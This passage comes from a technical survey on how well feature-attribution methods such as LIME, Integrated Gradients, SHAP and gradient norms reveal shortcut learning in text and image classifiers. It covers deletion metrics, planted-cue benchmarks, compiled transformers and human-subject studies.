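Researchers often use AOPC to compare explanations of different models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that this can mislead, because the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model's inner workings. For example, given a text with two cues, one model might return 1 only if both are present, while another returns 1 if either is. AOPC is calculated here by deleting the cues one after the other and averaging the two falls from the original output. The first model drops to 0 after the first deletion and stays there, so the average is 1. The second stays at 1 until both cues are gone, so the average is 0.5. The order of deletion makes no difference in either model, so the gap between the scores doesn't reflect the quality of the attributions.

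The remedy is to rescale each score according to the limits for that model. Finding the limits exactly can require the model's output for every subset of words, as exact Shapley values do. *Normalized AOPC* acknowledges how much computation this takes and calls for faster measures. Rescaling also doesn't address the first objection, because the limits are also calculated from texts with words deleted.

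### Equal amounts of retained text

Some tests of generative models use soft perturbation, which avoids a fixed cut-off between important and unimportant words. The software keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. It then measures how much the next-token probabilities change. A method does better on the soft version of sufficiency if keeping its high-scoring tokens preserves the original output.

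This gives an advantage to methods with high scores overall. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.81 and 0.25. The order is the same, but the first method keeps 70% of the tokens on average and the second only 53%. The first will usually preserve the output better because more of the text survives. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

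$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the share to keep. For a target of 70%, the second method needs an $\alpha$ of 0.5, which turns 0.81 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.5. The two methods then get the same result, as they should. The full test repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

The correction changed the rankings. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the uncorrected sufficiency test ranked random scores second of eight methods, at 0.132. Integrated Gradients scored 0.089, and Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation inside the model, came last at 0.032. Random scores had kept 80 words on average, Integrated Gradients 18 and Value Zeroing 8. With the number of words kept equal, random scores fell to last place and Value Zeroing rose to second, behind attention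 weights.

In the corrected comprehensiveness test on the same reviews, however, random scores got 0.412, slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients and four other methods. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, random scores also beat Integrated Gradients on average over five datasets, by 0.377 to 0.366. On short film-review sentences, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed at least half the text. It is unclear whether the attributions are poor or the models need a lot of context.

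Grad-ELLM's good results for comprehensiveness may be partly due to tuning, because its developers used the same measures they report to choose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model. Zeroed embeddings are also unlike natural text, no matter how many there are.

### Explanations under domain shift

Shortcuts do most harm when a model is used on data from a new source, so it would be useful to know whether explanations stay faithful there. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, fine-tuned BERT on one set of reviews and explained its predictions on others. They rescaled both measures so that higher is better. In many cases the scores were higher on the other reviews, although the researchers had expected the explanations to get worse.

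Scores can rise on unfamiliar text without the explanations improving, as the random baseline shows. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the sufficiency of Integrated Gradients was 0.25 on other Yelp reviews and 0.41 on film-review sentences. The random baseline rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's small advantage disappeared. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, the random baseline had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, better than attention weights at 0.22. One possible reason is that predictions on unfamiliar reviews are more fragile, so removing almost any words disturbs them.

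Chrysostomou and Aletras advise trusting a method in a new domain only if it beats random scores, and by as wide a margin as possible. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients beat random scores in every test. For a model trained on film-review sentences, their margin in comprehensiveness grew from 0.20 on similar sentences to 0.31 on full IMDB reviews.

### Effects and reasons

A deletion test can expose some false alarms. If an attribution highlights "7/10" and the output stays the same without it, the developer has reason to doubt the highlight, although a redundant cue could also keep the output unchanged. The test is less helpful with misses, because a low comprehensiveness score suggests that the attribution has left something out but does not identify the missing word.

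The test also can't be used to distinguish a shortcut from a good reason. Suppose removing "7/10" lowers one classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.40, and removing "superb" has the same effect on another classifier. Both attributions get a comprehensiveness of 0.55. The score doesn't depend on whether the developer wanted the first classifier to use the rating.

Deleting the same word can change two models' predictions for different reasons. Take the premise "A man is asleep on the sofa" and the hypothesis "Nobody is asleep". A model that uses the meaning of both sentences predicts a contradiction, and so does a model that has merely learned to associate "nobody" with contradictions. Deleting "nobody" leaves "is asleep", which no longer contradicts the premise, so the first model should change its answer. The second model also changes its answer, because the word it relied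 on is gone. An attribution that highlights "nobody" is faithful to both models and passes the deletion test for both. Changing the premise to "The house is empty" reveals the difference, because the hypothesis now follows from the premise but the second model still predicts a contradiction.

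## Testing explanations with planted shortcuts

Researchers who run a deletion test do not know which words the model relied on. They can find out by planting a shortcut, which means adding an artificial cue to the training data, making the labels follow it, and checking that the trained model follows it too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that human annotations cannot supply this kind of ground truth.

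### Planting a cue in text

Bastings and colleagues designed such a test for text classifiers. They used SST2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic, and trained both BERT and a recurrent network on each. They planted one of three shortcuts at a time:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third token, "contoken", is also in the text |
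| Ordered pair | "#0" before "#1" means label 0, and "#1" before "#0" means label 1 |

The two-token rules are closer to real shortcuts. A "3" close to a "10", as in "3/10", can signal a negative film review, but a "3" alone does not, nor do the two numbers at opposite ends of the text.

Bastings and colleagues created each example by picking a text from the dataset and a label, both at random. They inserted the tokens for that label at random positions, at most 50 tokens apart in the two-token rules, and replaced the text's original label with the chosen one. These examples made the dataset 20% larger. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary, so no real text contradicted the rule. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts and kept the labels, so that the model could not rely on either token alone.

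They then tested the models on texts that all contained the cue. The labels were random with respect to everything else in the text, so a model could predict them only from the cue. BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7% in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Control models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The models with the shortcut could still do the real task, and their average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

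These checks do not show that the model learned the full token-in-context shortcut. Every text in that test set contains "contoken", so a model that ignored it and used only "#0" and "#1" would also score 100%. The training data make this less likely, but the test does not rule it out. An attribution that leaves out "contoken" might therefore be correct. Testing the model on texts with "#0" but no "contoken" would show whether it uses "contoken".

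### How often each method found the cue

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, which is the share of the cue's tokens that appear at the top of the ranking. For a cue of two tokens, they looked at the top two. The results for BERT ranged widely across the nine combinations:

| Method | Configuration | Lowest precision | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | L1 or L2 norm | 0.87 | 1.00 |
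| Gradient | Mean of the entries | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gradient times input | Logit or probability | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | Zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mask baseline, logit | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mask baseline, probability | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | Padding baseline, logit | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | Padding baseline, probability | 0.10 | 0.81 |
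| LIME | 100 copies, words deleted | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect at finding the planted tokens. Its lowest precision, 0.87, was for the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long as SST2 sentences. Averaging the entries of the gradient vectors instead of taking their norm cut precision by more than half. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which had used averaging, found a planted token in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

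Integrated Gradients depended heavily on the baseline, and it worked best overall with the mask token as the baseline and the logit as the output to explain. Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 made little difference. LIME improved with 1,000 copies instead of 100, but 3,000 added little. It usually did better when it replaced missing words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's fine-tuning inputs include the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

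Gradient times input seems to have given the cue a large score almost every time, but often with the wrong sign, as if the cue counted against the prediction. This may explain its poor results. For the single token in SST2, the method ranked the cue first in 29% of the sentences, but the cue's average rank was 17. Its average rank in the other 71% must therefore have been about 23, at or near the bottom for sentences of this length. The same calculation for IMDB gives an average rank of about 257 when the cue was not first, again near the bottom. A developer who looked at both ends of the ranking would probably have found the cue.

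The methods ranked in the opposite order on the recurrent network. For the six combinations with two-token cues, the precision of the gradient norm was between 0.50 and 0.56, usually because it found one token and missed the other. On SST2 with the token in context, a developer would have had to read an average of 11 tokens down the ranking to see both parts of the cue, compared with 2 for BERT. Gradient times input scored 1.00 on all three single-token cues and between 0.35 and 0.92 on the others. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. A method that works on one kind of network may therefore fail on another that has learned the same shortcut.

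### What the gradient norm's success supports

Zafar and colleagues' randomization test suggested that the norm mostly reflects what BERT learned before fine-tuning. Pretraining cannot explain why the norm ranked the planted tokens first, because those tokens did not exist then. But a new token might have a large gradient just because its vector is unusual. A fair control would insert equally new tokens that have no link to the label and check whether the norm ranks them first too.

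Precision also measures only missed cues, not false alarms. Every ranking has a word at the top, even when the model has learned no shortcut. A developer who sees an odd word there doesn't know whether it is a cue or how many words a cue might contain. For the ordered pair, the norm highlights both tokens regardless of their order, so the developer would still have to work out the rule.

A planted cue is also easier to find than most real ones. It predicts the label perfectly and appears in a sixth of the enlarged training set. More importantly, the rest of the text is unrelated to the label. A real "10/10" usually comes with praise, and gradients can miss redundant cues. The planted examples rarely have this problem, because in about half of them the rest of the text suggests the opposite label. The near-perfect precision is good evidence that the norm finds a strong, isolated cue in BERT,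 but much weaker evidence that it would find a rating at the end of an enthusiastic review. All the figures also come from a single training run.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) looks at weaker cues in Yelp reviews. In 100 test reviews with planted words, SHAP gave those words relatively large positive scores for the highest label and large negative scores for the lowest, in line with the correlation in the training data. The scores shrank as the researchers weakened the correlation. Faithful scores should shrink this way if BERT relies less on a weaker cue, although an average score doesn't show how often the cue reaches the top of the ranking.

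### Tags and blur in radiographs

Measuring false alarms requires a model that ignores the cue. In their 2022 study of unknown spurious correlations, Adebayo and colleagues compared models with and without a planted shortcut. All were convolutional image classifiers, so the results are not direct evidence about transformer language models. The models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand radiograph, graded knee arthritis, or identified dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same class.

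The researchers tested whether a network had learned the cue by adding it to images that the network did not assign to the cue's class. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to that class. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They excluded networks that met neither criterion from the comparison.

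They then compared attribution maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two images of random noise. They defined three measures:

- The known-cue measure compares the spurious network's map for an image with the cue to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- The unknown-cue measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues take a high value to mean that a developer who has only such images is unlikely to notice the fault.
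- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two networks for an image with the cue. A high value suggests that the normal network looks as if it relies on the cue too.

For the hand radiographs, the results were as follows:

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
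| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also seemed to highlight it when the network did not. To check for false alarms more directly, Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal network's map with the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag. For the gradient, the similarity was 0.56, not far below the 0.65 for the network that did rely on it. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-cue value for the tag and also the most false alarms. That makes sense if it works like an edge detector, as the randomization tests suggested, because a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

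None of the methods did well with the blur. But another table in the paper's appendix gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what seems to be the same known-cue comparison, so the low figures for the blur are less certain than those for the tag.

### From similar maps to missed shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-cue measure that attributions do not expose an unknown tag when the images don't contain it. Their own similarity scale does not fit this conclusion well. They class an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity and one above 0.75 as high. For three of the four methods, the maps of spurious and normal networks had an SSIM of only 0.35 to 0.39. If similar maps mean that a shortcut is hard to detect, the tag should have been fairly easy to detect with these three methods.

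But different maps don't make a shortcut detectable either. Two normal networks with different starting weights could also have weakly similar maps, and then a value of 0.37 would not be evidence about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind but do not report how similar the normal networks' maps were to one another. The measure also requires a normal network for comparison, and a developer has only the suspect one.

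A high value may not mean the explanation is flawed, since even a faithful attribution cannot highlight a cue that the input does not contain. To confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to use inputs that contain the cue and explain the output for the class associated with it. They also ran a study with 200 people to test whether users could spot the shortcuts.

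### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. They showed this with artificial heatmaps for simple pictures of shapes with a planted stripe. An ideal set highlighted the shape for the normal network. For the spurious network, it highlighted the stripe, or the place where the stripe would be in pictures of the stripe's class. Another set was pure noise. The unknown-cue measure was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise. Even the known-cue measure was 0.965 out of 1 for the noise. A developer could not tell from these numbers which set was useful.

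Their alternative replaces the developer with a second classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different starting weights. The second classifier predicts from a single explanation which kind of network produced it. It is trained on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and the Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy on explanations from the other 60. Guessing would score 0.5. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.82 and the noise 0.51, so the measure separates them clearly. It also accounts for the ordinary variation between retrained networks, which a comparison of two maps cannot do.

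Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of simple shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on another. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about shortcuts, even if people cannot see it.

However, the second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks that rely on the same cue, each labeled with the correct answer. A developer looking for an unknown cue would not have this data, because she would need to know the cue to train 70 networks with it and 70 without it.

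The extra information also probably does not concern what the network relies on. The most striking result is for pictures that neither contain the cue nor belong to its class. On these pictures, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.49, because by design they are the same for both kinds of network. For Integrated Gradients, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* reports 0.59 to 0.69 on the same set of shapes and at least 0.98 on the other. The real maps therefore distinguished the networks better than the ideal ones, even though a faithful map of this kind would contain no clue in these cases. Training with a cue probably leaves small traces throughout a network, which the classifier learned to recognise. These traces might be useful for automatic screening, but they would not lead a developer to the tag.

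### Chest X-rays with varying amounts of contamination

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained a convolutional network to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, adding a cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The cue was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines or a dark area across the lower part of the image. To measure whether an explanation found the cue, they calculated the share of the cue's pixels that were among the 10% of pixels with the highest scores. They included only images for which adding or removing the cue reversed the prediction. This check is stricter than a score for the whole network because it confirms that the cue mattered for each image.

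SHAP performed best of the five post-hoc methods. It did extremely well with the tag but poorly with the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to how SHAP divides an image into patches. A small tag can fit inside one patch, while thin lines run through many. Grouping the words of a review into phrases or sentences is a similar choice, and it could make a cue that spans several groups harder to see.

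Guided backpropagation gave the cue about the same share of high scores whether or not the training images had contained it. Sun and colleagues treat this as a failure, since an ideal method should give the cue no high scores when it was absent from the training data. But they counted only images in which the cue changed the prediction, so even a network that never saw the cue in training did respond to it in those images. Some of the high scores may therefore be correct. Images for which adding the cue has no effect would be a better test for false alarms.

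Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking trained networks, whereas Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient norm was the best choice for BERT. The two studies have little in common beyond planting a cue, and neither tested the other's preferred method.

### Actor names in GPT-2

Few researchers have used planted shortcuts to test word-level attributions for models that generate text. In the clearest example, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They made two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews and replaced actors' names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They put each review in a prompt, and GPT-2 answered "A" for negative or "B" for positive.

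The cue was much rarer than in the tests on BERT. It appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews, but it had a large effect:

| Review | Accuracy with the original actor | Accuracy with the misleading actor |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% |

When the cue appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every review with the misleading actor. In another experiment, each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and only 80% of these had the matching label. Accuracy still fell by 4 points, so a shortcut can lower accuracy even when it is rare and not perfectly reliable.

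Eshuijs and colleagues then inserted either the name of the actor associated with negative reviews or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews. A useful attribution method should give the actor's name a larger absolute score than the random one. The random name is the control that the tests on BERT lacked, because it is the same kind of word in the same place but is not a cue. LIME separated the names better than Integrated Gradients at every cue frequency tested. The researchers did not test the gradient norm, so its success on BERT remains unconfirmed for models of this kind.

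They also tested a new method, Head-based Token Attribution. They had swapped internal values between runs with different names and found that a few attention heads in the late layers respond to the actor's name and shift the output towards one label. The method selects the heads with the strongest effect. For each token, it multiplies each selected head's attention weight by how much the token's value vector favours one label over the other, then adds up the results. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. It separated the names about as well as LIME overall, and left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off.

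The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes this shortcut. They acknowledge that it may not work for other shortcuts. But it also did better than LIME and Integrated Gradients at finding the rating "4/10" in reviews without a planted name. It gave "10" a higher score than "4", since GPT-2 reads from left to right and cannot combine the two numbers until it reaches the second. The score therefore marks where the model has gathered the information, which may not be where the information came from. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a full stop could get the highest score if the model has collected the meaning of the whole sentence there.

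Other recent tests on generative models use different kinds of evidence. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* compares attributions with the tokens that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as necessary for answering a question. This tests whether the highlights match relevant evidence, but the model under study may have used something else. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* tests attributions by removing and keeping tokens. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted information by training language models on invented facts, but they tested methods that trace an answer to training documents, not to words in the prompt. Nobody seems to have published a planted-shortcut comparison of word-level methods on a large language model from 2025 or 2026.

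### Transformers with known programs

Training a model on a planted cue makes the cue important but leaves most of the network unexplained. Researchers can get fuller ground truth by building a transformer from a program. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns programs written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute, into the weights of transformers that run them. For example, if the program checks whether the first token appears again later, we know which tokens affect the answer and which attention head compares them.

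The resulting networks are unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and only a small part of each network performs the task (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). Their benchmark, *InterpBench*, therefore contains 86 small transformers trained to follow known programs. During training, the software copies internal values from one input's run into another's. It penalises the network if the output does not change as the program requires, or if the output changes when the copied part has no role in the program. The finished weights look much more like those of an ordinary model.

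Gupta and colleagues used these models to compare methods for finding the internal components that carry out a task. One method, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection between components, performed poorly in its basic form, but a version based on Integrated Gradients was among the strongest. For planted tokens in BERT, by contrast, the simple gradient norm beat Integrated Gradients. The two tests differ in almost every other respect, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither ranking can be assumed to hold for the other task.

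*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also uses compiled transformers to study internal mechanisms. In principle, researchers could use the same models to test at least whether attributions identify the input words that matter. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes attribution as helpful for debugging and initial audits but insufficient for explaining a model's internal computation.

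Good results on compiled models would also need confirmation on real ones. *Tracr* cautions that compiled models will always be simpler and probably easier to interpret. Conversely, a method that works on a real model might fail on a compiled one because it depends on some property that only trained models have.

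## Whether people can find shortcuts with highlighted words

A planted-shortcut test shows whether an explanation ranks the cue highly, but not whether a person who sees the highlights will notice the cue, recognise it as a fault and reject the model. Researchers have studied whether people do this, using students and crowd workers, and their results range from clear success to no measurable benefit.

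### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again:

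| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but 12 students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, probably because both mistakes suggested it. The study also had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. It didn't compare the flawed classifier with a good one, so the explanations might have lowered trust in a good model too.

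Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the test with better controls and 242 crowd workers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images, without seeing explanations. The model was wrong about half the images, so recognising the animal did not help. In the third round, participants who had studied the predictions alone were right 62.9% of the time. Those who had also seen maps unrelated to the model scored 61.4%, and those who had seen maps from Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions of an image, scored 84.1%. Those who had seen SmoothGrad or occlusion maps scored about 78%. The original finding therefore holds even for people without training in machine learning.

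Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations of a newsgroup classifier that relied on words from post headers, such as "Posting". They trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not carry over to other texts, and asked crowd workers which version would do better in the real world. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but much less accurate on web pages about Christianity and atheism (57.3% to 69.0%). Participants who read explanations of six posts, with six words in each explanation, were good at picking the better version. They did better still when software chose posts whose explanations covered many different words, which makes up for some of what a single explanation leaves out.

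### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues supplemented automatic measures with a study of 200 people. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues. Fifty-one participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

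The study compared three kinds of explanation with a control that showed only predictions. One was SmoothGrad. Another was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as a hospital tag. The third ranked the training images by their influence on the prediction. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

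| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the spurious models, whichever explanation they were given, and that informed participants rejected them only when given TCAV explanations.

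All three explanations lowered uninformed participants' median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the differences from the control were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that gave the model that rating might well deploy it. The ranking of training images also lowered the rating of the normal model to 3, so it seems to have made people more sceptical in general. SmoothGrad left the normal model's rating at 4.

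Medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure. Informed participants without explanations even preferred the spurious model to the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise. A rating also doesn't show whether someone had identified the cue, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues checked for this in the students' answers. TCAV's advantage among informed participants makes sense because it scores a named concept, but someone has to suspect the tag before they can use TCAV to test for it.

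### Predicting a text classifier's answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One of the two models was a recurrent network that classified sentences from film reviews, and the other used tabular data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

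In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its answers for new ones. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other version, they saw an input and the model's answer, and predicted the model's answer for an edited copy of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original. The researchers balanced the examples so that nobody could succeed just by giving the correct label.

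On tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from an average of 70.7%. On text, it raised accuracy by 1.0 point from 62.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +11, which is too wide to rule out a useful benefit. None of the other four methods, including one that combined all the rest, clearly improved accuracy on text either. Colin and colleagues criticise the design because everyone first made the predictions without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains. Practice alone probably doesn't explain LIME's result on tabular data, since participants had the same practice before seeing the other methods' explanations, which raised accuracy by at most 5.3 points.

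One failure shows how LIME's weights could mislead students. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but it classified the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME had listed five words from the original, including the three that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a constant term of 0.91. A student who trusted those weights would have expected the prediction to stay positive.

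Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings were related to whether the students then predicted the model's output correctly. Studies that ask people to rate explanations can therefore show which format people like, but not which one would help them find a fault. For example, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a study of fake reviews in which participants compared highlighted words with explanations written by a language model and rated both on several aspects of quality.

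### Editing reviews to change the verdict

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave 173 crowd workers a more active task, in which they worked with classifiers that distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify such reviews correctly about 60% of the time, while BERT did so 89.8% of the time, so it must have used patterns that most readers don't notice.

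Participants guessed the classifier's answer for a review and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence. They could see the new prediction after each edit. Their edits had to preserve the guest's experience, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent rude staff. Each person worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. All groups except the control saw explanations during training, and no group saw them during the test.

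Two groups saw highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients. For two others, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 further hotel reviews, where it agreed with BERT 88.2% of the time. One of these groups saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights. The other also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each class. The table gives the share of BERT's predictions that participants managed to reverse:

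| Explanation during training | Training reviews | Test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Linear model's word weights | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and word list | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Integrated Gradients helped people while they could see it but had no measurable benefit afterwards. LIME did not help at either stage, even though participants paid attention to its highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of first substitutions changed a word among the top fifth of highlighted words, compared with 20% expected by chance.

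The word list made the clearest difference. A highlight shows that a word mattered in one review, so the reader has to remember it and work out whether it matters in others. The list shows the pattern across thousands of reviews. But it comes from a much simpler model and may omit anything BERT does with combinations of words.

None of the explanations helped participants guess the classifier's answers. Even when they could see the exact word weights of a linear classifier, they were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% without the weights. To guess an answer, a reader has to add up the evidence from the whole review, but may need only one useful association to reverse it.

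### How readers distort the highlights

Readers can also misjudge a highlight itself. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences each, with words shaded in different strengths of red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers shaded the words at random to separate the effect of the shading from the effects of the words.

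Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But participants also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight characters, and to words with strong positive or negative sentiment. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Participants gave higher ratings as the experiment went on, and judged each shade partly by comparison with the other shades in the sentence. One participant gave a full stop only a 3, despite its red shading, because they could not see why it would matter.

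The effect of word length also appeared in a study of 25 German speakers and in a 60-person study that used real Integrated Gradients scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found it again with SHAP values and texts from Wikipedia. The other effects were less consistent. Capital letters, for example, affected the ratings in the German study but not in the first English one.

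These biases could make readers miss a shortcut that the attribution has correctly found. A rating such as "7/10" is short and contains no emotional word, so a reader may pay less attention to it than to an equally red "outstanding". But a reader might instead pay more attention to "7/10", since numbers received relatively high importance ratings in the German study, where the model's supposed task was checking facts.

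Bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length, because every word had the same area for its score. Adjusting the colours removed the drift in ratings over the experiment but introduced a different distortion for word length. Neither display corrected most of the other biases.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that high attribution scores in large language models were concentrated on whitespace, delimiters and the question itself. For one model, 29.5% of indent tokens had scores in the top 5%. Intervening at one indent changed the wording of the response, so such scores may be faithful. But a reader cannot tell from a highlighted space what information the model stored there.

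### Trust in sensible highlights

When the highlighted words are the ones a reader would have chosen, they are only weak evidence that the model works sensibly if faulty models often produce the same highlights. Suppose there are 100 sound sentiment classifiers and 100 that rely on ratings. An attribution method highlights only sensible words for 90 of the sound ones and, because it often misses the rating, for 80 of the faulty ones. Of the 170 classifiers that look sensible, 90 are sound, so the highlights should raise a developer's confidence that a classifier is sound from 50% to only 53%.

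In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), about 100 crowd workers in each condition judged the sentiment of 50 reviews with help from a RoBERTa classifier that was right 84% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. For beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw the classifier's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME highlights for that answer. The highlights made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. But on book reviews, people who saw highlights did better when the classifier was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easier to spot.

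Some participants used the highlights to read faster, which suggests one way highlights can mislead. If a review begins with praise but ends in disappointment, and the classifier wrongly labels it positive, the highlights mark the praise, and a reader who skims them may miss the ending.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any condition, and that people distrusted a very poor classifier regardless of the explanation it came with. A classifier that relies on a shortcut is harder to catch by its performance, because it may make few visible mistakes.

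### Highlighted words and the rule that connects them

Even a reader who notices the right words may not know what the model does with them. Suppose an attribution for a positive review highlights "7" and "10". At least three rules would fit, and they lead to different results on other texts:

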